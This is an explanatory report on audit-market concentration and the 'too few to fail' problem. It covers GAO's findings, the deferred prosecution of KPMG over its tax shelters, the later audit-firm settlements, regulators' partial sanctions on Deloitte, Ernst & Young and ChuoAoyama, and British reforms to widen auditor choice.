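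### Why GAO still warned about losing another firm

GAO found little harm in a market with four large firms, but this does not show that three would be enough. To estimate the effect of losing another firm, GAO simulated the exit of the smallest and distributed its clients in the same proportions as Andersen's. The concentration index rose from 2,300 to about 3,000 in that simulation, and to 3,124 when GAO instead simulated a merger of the two smallest firms.

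If one of the four firms failed, the loss of choice would matter more to large companies than the change in the concentration index. Eighty-six percent of large companies told GAO they were unlikely to hire a midsize firm, so many would have only one or two possible new auditors. The failed firm's clients would all have to pay to change auditors, and the surviving firms might drop smaller clients to make room for them. Companies might also publish their audited accounts late, leaving investors without current information. Fee data from years when all four firms were operating would not show any of this harm.

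Past audit fees were also becoming a less reliable guide to future fees. Some experts told GAO that in the 1980s and 1990s firms had sold audits cheaply to win more profitable consulting work from the same clients. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted that work, so the firms had less reason to keep audit fees low.

GAO could not say how likely the loss of another large firm was. Besides criminal charges, the firms risked a ruinous lawsuit. A jury had recently found BDO Seidman, the sixth-largest firm, liable for $521.7 million, and the firm planned to appeal. Some officials from the Big Four and the insurance industry said the four had no insurance against the very largest claims. GAO could not measure the risk because the firms did not publish full information on their coverage or legal costs.

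The 2003 study ends with advice to regulators and prosecutors, which Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future* called "far more startling than its findings". GAO suggested that they consider how a penalty would affect the audit market and, where appropriate, punish the responsible partners and employees instead of the whole firm. It also raised the possibility of contingency plans for the loss of a large firm.

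GAO saw a danger that this leniency could lead the firms to believe they were "too few to fail", meaning that no authority would put one out of business because too few others could do its work. That belief creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the loss. A partner who is sure the firm will survive any scandal has less reason to turn away a profitable client with doubtful accounts. GAO told the authorities to weigh this danger against the risk of losing a firm, but did not say how.

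## Why prosecutors did not indict KPMG, 2005

On 13 June 2005, two weeks after the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction, KPMG's lawyers met Deputy Attorney General James Comey to argue against indicting the firm. Prosecutors in New York had spent more than a year investigating KPMG for selling illegal tax shelters to wealthy people. On 29 August the Justice Department charged KPMG with conspiracy to defraud the tax authorities, but agreed to drop the charge if the firm paid $456 million and met other conditions. KPMG survived. Academics and regulators have disagreed about whether the largest audit firms can now assume that no one will close them.

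### The tax shelters

KPMG sold four main tax shelters between 1996 and 2003, under the names FLIP, OPIS, BLIPS and SOS. Each produced a paper loss that a client could set against real income or investment gains. According to the Department of Justice, KPMG offered them only to people who needed at least $10 million or $20 million in losses. Costs and fees came to 5 to 7 percent of the income a client wanted to shelter.

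The shelters generated at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax, according to *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), an announcement by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. That is about 23 cents per dollar of false loss. At that rate, a client who paid between $1 million and $1.4 million to shelter a $20 million gain avoided roughly $4.5 million in tax.

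BLIPS, for example, relied on a loan that was supposed to finance an investment. Prosecutors said the loans were shams and that at least one bank never paid out the money. KPMG gave clients opinion letters defending the tax treatment. It later admitted that the letters were false because they described the deals as real investments when the clients only wanted a tax loss. KPMG also admitted that its staff had hidden the shelters from the IRS by failing to register them, disguising the losses on tax returns and making false claims of lawyer-client privilege.

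According to the charges, KPMG's tax experts had warned its leaders that the shelters were close to frivolous and that selling them could lead to a criminal investigation. In a statement of facts quoted by PBS, the firm acknowledged that the fraud went up to "the highest levels of KPMG's tax management" and involved dozens of partners. Prosecutors had cited the seriousness and spread of wrongdoing when they charged Andersen, and by those two measures the case for indicting KPMG was at least as strong.

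### The terms of the agreement

No grand jury indicted KPMG, but prosecutors filed a criminal charge themselves, in a document called an information, and agreed to defer the case until 31 December 2006.

Of the $456 million, KPMG paid $100 million in civil fines for failing to register the shelters and $128 million in criminal fines, which represented its fees from them. The other $228 million was restitution for taxes the government could no longer collect, because KPMG had resisted handing over documents until the legal time limit ran out. The New York Sun's *KPMG Set To Pay $456M To Avoid Prosecution* reported that the firm would pay in three instalments, about half at once and the rest during 2006.

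KPMG also had to close two parts of its tax practice, including the one that advised wealthy individuals. It could no longer deal in ready-made tax products, and it accepted limits on fees not based on hours worked. Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, would monitor its compliance for three years, and the IRS would then monitor its tax practice for another two. If KPMG broke the agreement, prosecutors could revive the case and would already have the firm's admission of guilt. Andersen had refused to admit guilt in 2002, partly because it feared losing its licences.

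None of these limits applied to KPMG's audits. The *Statement of Donald Nicolaisen, SEC Chief Accountant, Regarding KPMG LLP Agreement* (2005), issued the same day, said that the misconduct lay outside the audit practice and required no action from the commission. The PCAOB's *Board Issues Statement Regarding Oversight of KPMG* also expressed confidence in the firm's ability to audit public companies. KPMG's audit clients therefore had little reason to fear that the firm would lose the right to sign their accounts.

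KPMG met the conditions, and a judge dismissed the charge in January 2007, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

### What officials said and what others inferred

Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained the decision in general terms, saying that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and others connected with it, and "can even have an impact on the national economy". The department's long-standing principles required it to consider such collateral consequences. His *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference* (2005) do not mention Andersen or the number of audit firms.

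Rediff's *Tax fraud* (2005) said that prosecutors had settled with KPMG to avoid repeating the job losses at Andersen, though it acknowledged that Gonzales and other officials had refrained from linking the two cases. The New York Sun suggested that the deal might prevent the kind of client departures that had put Andersen out of business.

Gonzales was probably thinking of the hundreds of public companies that KPMG audited, since the loss of a tax adviser would hardly affect the national economy. But prosecutors may also have been rewarding the firm for its cooperation, which the department's rules required them to consider. In March 2005 David Kelley, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, was still unimpressed by that cooperation. He told KPMG's executives that he had "seen a lot better from big companies", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States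 v. Stein* (2008). KPMG then appealed to his superior, Comey. Its lead lawyer, Robert Bennett, stressed how hard the firm had pressed its own employees to cooperate.

The court's account does not explain why the department changed its mind between that meeting and the settlement. The judges thought an indictment would have been "fatal" to KPMG, but they were explaining why the firm gave in. Fear of another collapse like Andersen's probably had a strong influence on prosecutors too, though there is little direct evidence for it.

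### What happened to the individuals

On the day of the settlement, prosecutors announced charges against nine people, including KPMG's former deputy chairman, Jeffrey Stein. By October there were 19 defendants, 17 of them former KPMG partners or employees. GAO had suggested a similar approach in 2003, that authorities punish responsible individuals instead of a whole firm where appropriate. Most of the cases failed because of how prosecutors had used their power over KPMG.

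KPMG had always paid for lawyers when its staff were investigated over their work. But in January 2003 Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general who had announced Andersen's indictment, issued new guidance on charging companies. Under that guidance, prosecutors assessing a company's cooperation could count its payment of legal fees for "culpable" employees against it.

Prosecutors asked about employees' legal fees at their first meeting with KPMG's lawyers, in February 2004. According to one lawyer's notes, they warned that they would examine any voluntary payments "under a microscope". KPMG then limited its payments to $400,000 a person, offered them only to employees who cooperated, and ended them for anyone indicted. Over the following year, prosecutors told KPMG's lawyers whenever an employee was not cooperating fully. The lawyers warned those employees that KPMG would stop paying their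 fees, and KPMG fired those who still refused to cooperate.

District judge Lewis Kaplan ruled in 2006 that this pressure had violated the defendants' constitutional rights. In July 2007 he dismissed the charges against 13 of the 16 former KPMG staff still in the case, finding that none of the 13 could afford the defence they would have mounted with the firm's money. Kaplan wrote in *United States v. Stein* (2007) that the government had "threatened to indict, and thus to destroy" KPMG. The appeals court upheld the dismissals in August 2008, holding that the government's influence had been so overwhelming that KPMG's decision to cut off the fees counted as the government's own act.

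Four defendants went to trial that autumn. The jury convicted former KPMG employees John Larson and Robert Pfaff of 12 counts of tax evasion each, and an outside lawyer, Raymond Ruble, of ten, according to InvestmentNews' *Last of KPMG defendants found guilty*. It acquitted all three of conspiracy. The fourth defendant, David Greenberg, was acquitted on every count after five months in jail and three years of home confinement. The remaining two of the 19 had pleaded guilty, according to TaxProf Blog's tally. Prosecutors therefore convicted five people in what was then the largest criminal tax case the government had ever filed.

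The KPMG case shows how an audit firm's fragility can distort a prosecution. KPMG could not risk an indictment, so its staff lost the usual protection of having their legal fees paid as soon as prosecutors hinted that they disliked the payments. These failures do not show that punishing individuals is unworkable. In December 2006 the department changed its guidance so that prosecutors could count a company's payment of legal fees against it only if the company was paying them to obstruct an investigation.

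### The too-few-to-fail argument

In *Too Big to Fail* (2006), Lawrence Cunningham, a law professor at Boston College, described the danger of sparing KPMG. He first explains why going from four firms to three would matter more than going from five to four. Conflicts of interest and gaps in expertise already limit a large company's choice among four firms, and with only three, it could have no alternative to its current auditor. Cunningham writes that people can reasonably disagree about whether five or four firms are enough, but that there is little room to argue that three are.

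The authorities understand this, so they will be tempted to protect any large firm close to failing. Auditors understand it too, and in 2005 they saw the government decline to indict KPMG, whose guilt was not in doubt. Cunningham concludes that it would not be irrational for them to expect the same treatment. The result is moral hazard, which he thinks could cancel the improvements in auditing that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was meant to bring.

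This belief can do damage even if a firm's leaders do not share it. A few people on a single audit could approve doubtful accounts because they assume the firm will survive if someone finds out. Cunningham suggests that they might take comfort from the outcome of the KPMG prosecutions, but he wrongly states that the charges against every individual had been dismissed.

Protection would also give the largest firms an advantage over smaller rivals, which could not expect the same leniency. In *Audit Firms*, Albert Foer and Bernard Ascher of the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition law, argue that fear of losing another large firm, as happened with Andersen, limits the penalties regulators are willing to use. They propose encouraging the Big Four to pass some clients, and the accountants who serve them, to smaller firms.

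Cunningham wants an alternative system ready before a firm gets into trouble, so that the government can let the firm close. He favours insurance that would cover investors against losses from false accounts. He also points to a 1991 law that restricts rescues of large banks. Regulators can make an exception only if the Treasury secretary and two-thirds of the boards of both the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer agree. A similar rule could make it harder for officials to rescue an audit firm in a panic. It would not have changed the KPMG decision, because prosecutors saved the firm by declining to pursue a case.

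### When the largest fine is too small

A hypothetical example shows when protecting a firm from closure makes wrongdoing profitable. Suppose a firm can earn $100 million from a dishonest scheme, and the authorities catch one such scheme in four. On average, the firm collects the $100 million four times for every penalty it pays, so the penalty must exceed $400 million for such schemes to lose money.

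Now suppose that the firm could survive a fine of no more than $300 million, and that the authorities have ruled out closing it. The expected penalty is then at most one quarter of $300 million, or $75 million. That is $25 million less than the gain, so a firm that cared only about money would go ahead.

If *G* is the gain and *p* the chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than *G*/*p* to deter the firm. If *S* is the largest fine the firm can survive, fines alone will deter it only when *p* is greater than *G*/*S*. In the example, that is $100 million/$300 million, or one in three. The authorities could restore deterrence without closing the firm if they caught more than a third of such schemes. They could also imprison the partners responsible, which costs the firm no capital.

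Eric Talley, a law professor whose work Cunningham discusses, estimated how large a loss a Big Four firm could bear before a typical partner would rather leave than help pay for it. His estimates ranged from $454 million to $2.15 billion, and he called them very speculative. KPMG paid $456 million, near the bottom of that range, and survived. The $300 million limit in the example is therefore probably too low for a firm of this size, but a more profitable fraud would raise the same problem.

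### The later tax-shelter settlements

Prosecutors also did not indict the next two audit firms they investigated over tax shelters. In 2012 BDO USA, which had sold shelters when it was called BDO Seidman, paid $50 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. In March 2013 Ernst & Young paid $123 million under a non-prosecution agreement, in which the government files no charge.

Ernst & Young had sold four tax shelters to about 200 wealthy clients, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Agreement With Ernst & Young LLP*. Some of its staff had agreed not to create documents showing the tax motive, and had lied to the IRS about it. The firm admitted that certain partners and employees had done wrong, the kind of limited admission that prosecutors had rejected from Andersen. It also promised never again to promote any scheme the IRS had identified as tax avoidance.

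| | KPMG, 2005 | Ernst & Young, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge against the firm | Filed, then dismissed | None |
| Payment | $456 million | $123 million |
| Firm's fees from the shelters | $128 million | $123 million |
| Tax at stake | At least $2.5 billion | About $2 billion |
| Payment divided by fees | 3.6 | 1.0 |

Ernst & Young's payment matched its gross fees from the shelters, according to Fox Business's *Ernst & Young To Pay $123M To Resolve Probe*. By the reasoning in the example, a penalty equal to the gain deters a firm only if the firm is certain to be caught. Ernst & Young had also paid the IRS $15 million in 2003 to settle questions about whether it had registered its shelters properly. Even counting both payments, the firm could have expected to profit from selling the shelters unless its chance of being caught was above 89 percent. For KPMG, the threshold was 28 percent.

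These percentages are rough because fees are larger than profits and the calculation leaves out legal costs, lawsuits by clients and the income lost when a firm closes part of its tax practice. Partners also had personal reasons to be careful, since a jury convicted some at Ernst & Young.

The settlements only partly support the too-few-to-fail argument. Ernst & Young paid about a quarter of what KPMG had paid eight years earlier and survived, so fear of closing the firm cannot explain why prosecutors asked for so little. A more likely reason is that Ernst & Young had cooperated since about 2003, while KPMG had resisted. BDO also avoided indictment, although it was not one of the Big Four. If it had collapsed, innocent people would have lost their jobs, but the largest companies would still have had enough auditors. Prosecutors were also becoming less likely to charge companies in general,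 and fines were getting larger, according to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a study in the Texas Law Review. Concern about a shortage of auditors may have influenced the KPMG decision, but prosecutors also had reasons to settle that applied to many kinds of company.

### Are the Big Four really protected?

William McDonough, the PCAOB's first permanent chairman, denied in 2003 that the firms had any protection. "I am not responsible for the continuing existence of any of the Big Four," he told financial executives, according to *Big accounting firms not too big to fail*. He had already told the firms' leaders this in private. He accepted that losing one would be inconvenient, but said avoiding that was up to the firms.

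McDonough's warning carried some weight because his board could revoke a firm's registration. The government had also let Andersen fail only a year earlier, so a firm could not safely assume that its importance would protect it. But a regulator can easily issue a warning and doesn't have to act on it until a firm defies it. The KPMG settlement did not test whether McDonough would carry out his, since the misconduct was in tax and the board was satisfied with the firm's audits.

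Michael Power, a professor at the London School of Economics, doubted that the firms needed protection. He told a conference in Brussels that large audit firms were probably not "systemic" as banks are, according to Accountancy Age's *Big Four are 'not too big to fail'*. A failing bank can bring down others that have lent it money, whereas an audit firm's main assets are people who can take their skills elsewhere. Power thought the crisis after Andersen's collapse had been short and saw no real evidence that the market had failed. He also expected a global firm in trouble to break up into its national parts, and thought a government was unlikely to rescue it.

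GAO's count of the clients that moved from Andersen to new auditors supports him. If another closure would be just as manageable, prosecutors have less reason to hold back and firms have less reason to expect leniency. But the next firm's clients would have one fewer large firm to choose from. The too-few-to-fail argument also doesn't require a government rescue, only that prosecutors and regulators stop short of a fatal penalty, as they did with KPMG.

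James Peterson, a lawyer and former Andersen partner, thinks the more important question is whether the firms are "too frail to survive". Hanlon's *The Uncertain Future of the Big Four Accounting Firms* (2016) describes a talk in which Peterson called it politically implausible that law enforcement would let the firms off, because its duty is to carry out the law. He worried most about a single enormous lawsuit. He considered Andersen the most profitable and cohesive of the five large firms, yet it fell apart quickly. He expected the whole system of large private audit firms to collapse if another one failed.

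A serious objection to the moral hazard argument is that audit partners have good reason to be careful even if prosecutors spare their firm. Investors can still sue it, and the partners would lose their capital and income if it closed. In Talley's model, which considered only securities class actions, the chance that at least one of the Big Four would fail within a year was under 20 percent in most scenarios. Over five years, it approached certainty in the worst scenarios.

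Peterson shows that the firms are fragile, but fragility does not rule out moral hazard. Prosecutors have a strong reason not to indict a firm that would collapse as a result. And a partner who keeps a lucrative client by approving bad accounts may gain personally, while everyone in the firm bears the cost of a lawsuit.

Gabriel Markoff, then a recent law graduate, questioned whether criminal convictions destroy companies. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2012), he used a database of convicted organisations to find out what happened to the publicly traded ones. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives his results for the 51 such companies convicted between 2001 and 2010.

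| What happened after conviction | Companies |
|---|---|
| Still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name | 36 |
| Merged or bought on favourable terms | 11 |
| Failed for reasons other than the conviction | 4 |
| Failed because of the conviction | 0 |

Markoff concluded that the Justice Department should prosecute more companies and reserve deferred prosecution agreements for exceptional cases. Prosecutors could make convicted companies accept the same reforms through a plea agreement, and the threat of conviction would be a stronger deterrent.

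His sample probably makes conviction look safer than it is. Prosecutors who feared that a charge would destroy a company could offer it a deferred prosecution instead, which would have kept the most vulnerable companies out of his figures. The figures also could not include the Big Four, because they are partnerships with no publicly traded shares.

Markoff himself made an exception for companies that could lose their core business if convicted. An audit firm is a clear example because it needs the SEC's permission to keep auditing public companies after a felony conviction. The SEC might have given KPMG that permission, since the firm's misconduct had nothing to do with its audits. But KPMG's clients would have had the same reason to leave before the SEC decided as Andersen's clients had.

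## The first temporary bans, 2004–2007

KPMG's settlement did not involve its audits. In three other cases between 2004 and 2007, regulators in the United States and Japan punished a large firm over its audits while trying to keep it in business. The penalties ranged from a $1 million fine to an order to stop auditing about 2,300 clients. ChuoAoyama, the Japanese firm that received that order, closed just over a year later.

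### Five penalties short of closure

The table lists the main partial sanctions from the mildest to the harshest.

| Sanction | Who bears the cost | How it could become fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The partners | They would rather leave than pay it |
| Public order describing the firm's faults | The firm, and clients whose investors start to doubt their accounts | Clients leave faster than the firm can replace them |
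| Monitor or outside consultant | The firm, in fees and staff time | The monitor finds new wrongdoing, which brings a harsher penalty |
| Ban on new clients | The firm, and companies looking for an auditor | It lasts so long that the firm shrinks and its best staff leave |
| Suspension of existing audits | The firm's clients, then the firm | Clients hire another auditor and do not come back |

A regulator sets the size of a fine and can keep it within what the partners can afford. Deloitte, for example, paid $25 million over its audit of the cable company Adelphia, according to the SEC (2005). The regulator has less control over the cost of a public order, which depends on how many clients leave after reading it. The two harshest sanctions impose some of their cost directly on companies that did nothing wrong.

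### A public order: Deloitte, 2007

The PCAOB took its first disciplinary action against a Big Four firm on 10 December 2007. Deloitte had put a partner, James Fazio, in charge of auditing the 2003 accounts of Ligand Pharmaceuticals, whose customers could return its products. Accounting rules let such a company count a shipment as revenue only if it can reasonably estimate returns. Ligand had consistently underestimated its returns, and Fazio did not test the estimates properly. The company later cut its reported product sales by about $59 million, or 52 percent, according to the PCAOB (2007).

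The board punished the firm as well as the partner because Deloitte's managers had doubted Fazio's ability before the firm issued its opinion. Some had decided that he should stop auditing public companies, and eventually that he should be asked to resign, yet they left him in charge. The board censured Deloitte and fined it $1 million. It also barred Fazio for at least two years from associating with any accounting firm registered with the board. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied the findings. It set up a committee of senior partners with the power to supervise, retrain, restrict or remove auditors whose work raised concerns (Hamilton, 2007, *PCAOB Censures Big Four Audit Firm for First Time*).

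A $1 million penalty is small for a firm of Deloitte's size, so the case is close to a test of the effect of publicity alone. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015), in *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs*, compared Deloitte with the other three large firms over the three years after the order. Deloitte became less able to keep clients and win new ones, and its audit fees grew more slowly. Muriel (2013) found that clients in industries with frequent lawsuits were among those more likely to dismiss Deloitte.

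Boone and colleagues found little or no evidence that Deloitte's audits differed in quality from its rivals'. The firm therefore lost business because of the order without any clear sign that its work improved. But such studies usually infer quality from clients' published accounts and can miss faults that inspectors see in the audit files. The PCAOB's inspectors had found such faults at Deloitte in 2007. Firms have at least a year to correct them in private, and the board published its criticisms in October 2011 because Deloitte had not done enough, according to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011). In *Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms*, Boone, Khurana and Raman (2019) examined the board's next two censures of Big Four firms and again found little or no change in quality.

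### A ban on new clients: Ernst & Young, 2004

On 16 April 2004 Brenda Murray, the SEC's chief administrative law judge, barred Ernst & Young from taking new public-company audit clients for six months. Her decision, *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004), concerned the firm's independence from PeopleSoft, a business software company that it audited from 1994 to 1999.

Besides auditing PeopleSoft, Ernst & Young had two businesses tied to the company. Its tax group used PeopleSoft's programming tools to build a product for companies with employees abroad, sold it under a name that included PeopleSoft's, and paid PeopleSoft royalties. Its consultants also installed PeopleSoft software for other companies. The installation work brought in about $425 million over five years, roughly 250 times the $1.7 million the firm earned from the audits. Ernst & Young's and PeopleSoft's sales forces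 shared confidential information and pursued customers together.

The firm's lawyers called the proposed ban outrageous and unprecedented, and stressed that no audit had failed. They cited two cases involving firms that later became part of Ernst & Young. In 1978 the SEC had overturned a six-month ban on new clients for Ernst & Ernst, and in 1990 a judge had suspended only one local office of Ernst & Whinney, for 45 days. Murray was not persuaded, because Ernst & Young had promised a federal court in 1995 to obey the same independence rules and still admitted no wrongdoing. She also found that the firm had relied on its staff to report their own conflicts of interest, even when reporting them would cost the staff income.

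Ernst & Young said it was "surprised and disappointed" but did not appeal, according to Carlino's *E&Y won't challenge client ban*. The ban took effect on 26 April. The firm also gave up $2.16 million in PeopleSoft audit fees and interest, and hired an outside consultant to review its independence procedures.

The SEC's chief accountant, Donald Nicolaisen, then explained who counted as a new client. His letter, *Regarding the Initial Decision In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004), said the order was meant to discipline the firm, not punish its clients. Ernst & Young could not accept, solicit or negotiate new audits of public companies, but it could keep every existing client, including private ones about to list their shares and those that took over another company. Its foreign affiliates were exempt, and a company facing hardship could ask the SEC for guidance.

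Compliance Week (2004) described the ban as one of the toughest punishments the SEC had ever given for auditor misconduct. Ernst & Young probably lost little business as a result. GAO's 2008 figures imply that only about ten large companies moved from one Big Four firm to another in an average six-month period at that time. If Ernst & Young would otherwise have won a quarter of them, it missed out on two or three large clients. It would also have missed some smaller companies and new listings, though a company that particularly wanted Ernst & Young could wait until late October.

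The clearer change was in how the firm checked its own independence. The consultant had to report to the SEC after six months. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Motion for Expedited Entry of Final Order* (2004), the firm's chief executive and its head of quality and risk normally had to swear that the firm was independent of any newly listed company it audited during the ban. But the ban could not change the consulting business that had caused the trouble, because Ernst & Young had sold it in 2000.

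### A suspension of existing audits: ChuoAoyama, 2006

ChuoAoyama was PwC's Japanese firm and one of the four largest audit firms in the country. It was formed in 2000, when Chuo, which had 310 partners, merged with the much smaller Aoyama. Chuo had approved the accounts of three companies later involved in fraud cases before a much larger fraud emerged at Kanebo, a cosmetics and textile company.

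Kanebo had left 14 poorly performing subsidiaries out of its group accounts. It overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years, according to *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012). Prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices in July 2005 and charged three of its auditors, who pleaded guilty in March 2006.

On 10 May 2006 Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency (FSA), ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend most of its legally required audits from 1 July to 31 August. The FSA's *Disciplinary Actions against an Audit Firm and Certified Public Accountants* (2006) says the partners knowingly certified false accounts for five years, and also faults the firm's internal reviews, training and controls. Two partners lost their registration and a third was suspended for one year. The order applied to audits of listed companies and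 others with capital of at least 500 million yen, according to The Japan Times' *ChuoAoyama starts its partial penalty period* (2006). Accounting Today's *Japan's Misuzu Audit Disbands* reported that about 2,300 clients had to do without their auditor.

The Japanese financial world had expected a modest fine. The FSA had suspended an audit firm only once before, and that firm was small. But the FSA timed the suspension to limit the damage. Most Japanese companies end their financial year on 31 March and publish their accounts by the end of June, so the suspension fell when they needed an auditor least. The accountants' professional body also urged rival firms not to poach ChuoAoyama's clients.

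On the day of the order, PwC announced that it would create a second Japanese firm, Aarata, to open on 1 July as the suspension began. Aarata planned to have only 80 accountants by the end of the year, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. accounting firm to try again* (2006), but the suspension did not apply to it, and Toyota and Sony became clients. The rest of ChuoAoyama would reopen in September as Misuzu.

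### What the clients did

Japanese law required companies to have an auditor at all times, so ChuoAoyama's clients were supposed to find at least a temporary replacement. Skinner and Srinivasan used company filings to trace the firm's 469 clients on the two main sections of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They could determine when 453 of those clients made their choices.

| Client's choice | Companies | Share |
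|---|---|---|
| Left for another auditor, including Aarata | 155 | 34% |
| Hired a temporary auditor and returned | 199 | 44% |
| Went without an auditor and returned | 99 | 22% |

The 99 companies without an auditor appear to have been breaking the law, but the FSA did not strictly enforce it. When it announced the suspension, the FSA had said it was not sure every company could find a temporary auditor. With only three other large firms available, it had to tolerate the clients' breach of the rules to punish their auditor.

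Most of the companies that left PwC's two firms went to its three large rivals, which together audited 93 more companies on the exchange than the year before. All the smaller firms together audited 11 more. PwC also kept many of its most valuable clients. Aarata audited only 52 companies on the exchange in its first year, but they made up 8.8 percent of the market's total value, compared with 11.7 percent for Misuzu's 303.

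Skinner and Srinivasan studied whether clients leave an auditor because they distrust its work. Investors in Japan hardly ever sued auditors, so fear of lawsuits against the firm is unlikely to explain departures there, though it might have in Andersen's case. Excluding moves to Aarata, 23.7 percent of ChuoAoyama's clients changed auditors that year, compared with 1.2 percent at the other large firms. Larger and faster-growing companies, which probably need a trusted auditor more, were more likely to leave.

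Clients might also have followed their audit partners to new firms, as many of Andersen's had. Partners in Japan sign audit reports in their own names, so Skinner and Srinivasan could check for this. None of the companies that left PwC's two firms in 2006 had the same signatory before and after the move.

The results fit a reputation-based explanation, but the study may understate the effect of the suspension itself. ChuoAoyama audited 471 of the listed companies the year before prosecutors charged its auditors and 469 the year after, so a year of arrests and searches drove almost none away. Only ten of the 155 departures came before the suspension order. The suspension forced clients to look for another auditor, and a company that had already gone to that trouble had less reason to return. Skinner and Srinivasan acknowledge that clients may have left for reasons unrelated to audit quality.

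### The end of Misuzu

Misuzu lost no listed clients between September and mid-December 2006. Then accounting irregularities emerged at another of its clients, the brokerage Nikko Cordial. On 20 February 2007 PwC announced that Misuzu would close, although some Japanese newspapers attributed the decision to Misuzu's own managers. The firm finished its audits for the year ending in March, transferred staff and clients to other firms, and shut on 31 July.

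The suspension probably contributed to the firm's closure, even if it was not the direct cause. Skinner and Srinivasan argue that it did not doom the firm, because partners stayed, most clients came back, and the closure followed a new scandal, at Nikko Cordial. Their argument convincingly describes what people expected in the summer of 2006. But by December the firm had already lost a third of its listed clients and many of its most valuable ones, and a stronger firm might have survived the scandal.

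The closure was much more orderly than Andersen's. Clients had months to move, and often took their audit partners with them. But it left large Japanese companies with less choice. Aarata audited only 60 listed companies the following year, and the other three large firms had 83 percent of the market by value, up from 71 percent before the suspension.

### Why stopping existing audits is more dangerous

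Ernst & Young could still sign its clients' audit opinions in 2004, so they had no reason to leave before others did. At ChuoAoyama, every client that the order covered had to decide where to go, and any that waited risked finding the other large firms fully booked. A suspension can therefore start the kind of rush that emptied Andersen, even if the regulator intends the firm to reopen. The FSA avoided the worst disruption by choosing July and August. If it had suspended the firm in May and June, hundreds of companies might have missed the deadline for their accounts.

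A ban on new clients is safer than a suspension because companies rarely change auditors, but for the same reason it is a weak punishment. ChuoAoyama's large rivals lost 1.2 percent of their clients in a year. A firm that lost clients at that rate and could not replace them would shrink by about 0.6 percent in six months and about 6 percent in five years. The ban would become dangerous if existing clients took it as a sign that the firm's audits were bad, or if ambitious staff left because the firm could not take new clients. Those losses would build up more slowly than in a suspension, so a regulator would have time to lift the ban.

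## British and European competition reforms, 2006–2016

Regulators could close a large audit firm with less harm if big companies had more than four to choose from. Between 2006 and 2016 British and European authorities tried to widen that choice. Companies began to change auditors much more often, but in 2024 the Big Four still audited 87 percent of Britain's 350 largest listed companies.

### Oxera's study, 2006

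In September 2005 the British government and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the audit regulator, commissioned a study from Oxera, an economics consultancy. The study, *Competition and choice in the UK audit market* (2006), draws on 67 interviews, a telephone survey of 50 audit committee chairs, and data on more than 700 listed companies from 1995 to 2004. It concentrates on the FTSE 350, the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange (the FTSE 100) and the next 250. The Big Four audited all but one of the FTSE 100 and earned 99 percent of FTSE 350 audit fees. Only about 2 percent of FTSE 100 companies changed auditors in an average year, and more than 70 percent had not held a competitive tender for 15 years.

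Oxera used a statistical model to compare fees across industries and years, allowing for differences between companies. Companies paid more in industries with a higher concentration index, and even more if their own auditor had a large share of the industry. Oxera used the model to estimate that the 1998 merger of Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand raised fees by about 8 percent across the market and by another 4 percent for the merged firm's clients.

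This is much more than GAO found in the United States. On GAO's figures, a rise of one-third in the index would add less than 2 percent to the largest companies' fees. Oxera's 12 percent is also a model's prediction rather than a comparison of the fees clients paid before and after the merger.

A few companies, mainly FTSE 100 banks, had no effective choice of auditor in the short run. Only three of the Big Four had a significant share of bank audits, so a bank that wanted to leave one of them had two possible replacements. Independence rules could exclude one, and the other might have no suitable staff to spare. Many other companies could choose between only two or three firms.

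Oxera's interviewees thought a civil or criminal case over professional misconduct would be the most likely reason for one of the Big Four to leave the market. Oxera concluded that if one did leave, regulators would have to make exceptions to the independence rules so that large companies could find an auditor. Punishing one firm for bad audits could therefore lead regulators to relax a safeguard on the other three firms' audits.

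### Voluntary measures and the House of Lords, 2007–2011

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) first looked for steps that companies, investors and audit firms could take by themselves. In October 2006 it set up a Market Participants Group to advise on them, according to IAS Plus' *Report on choice in the UK audit market* (2007). A year later the group made 15 recommendations, including that audit committees explain their choice of auditor and that shareholders take more interest in that choice. The FRC hoped that the project would also make firms less likely to leave the market, and limit the disruption if one did.

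The measures had little effect. More than half of the listed companies that the FRC surveyed ignored guidance to disclose how often they held audit tenders and how long they had kept their auditor. Some of the others disclosed only that the auditor had been in place "for many years". The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Auditors* (2011) concluded that the recommendations "lacked teeth", and the FRC admitted that they had barely affected concentration.

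The committee was also troubled that auditors had given no warning of the 2007–2009 banking crisis. It cited an estimate that a FTSE 100 company kept its auditor for 48 years on average. This figure probably comes from the switching rate, since a rate of 2 percent a year implies an average stay of about 50 years. It does not mean that the typical company had already kept its auditor for half a century, though Barclays had used PwC or its predecessors since 1896.

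The committee recommended that FTSE 350 companies put their audits out to tender every five years and invite at least one firm from outside the Big Four. It was less convinced by joint audits, in which two firms sign the same opinion, as French law requires. Supporters said joint audits would help smaller firms start working for large clients. Critics replied that the second firm could also be from the Big Four, and that problems could be missed between the two firms' parts of the audit.

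The FRC told the committee that it "would not moderate our actions to protect a firm from failure". William McDonough had given American firms a similar warning in 2003. Both warnings were easy to give before a case arose. The FRC also wanted the government to announce in advance that it would break up the remaining firms if the Big Four became three, which would have given the survivors less to gain from a rival's closure.

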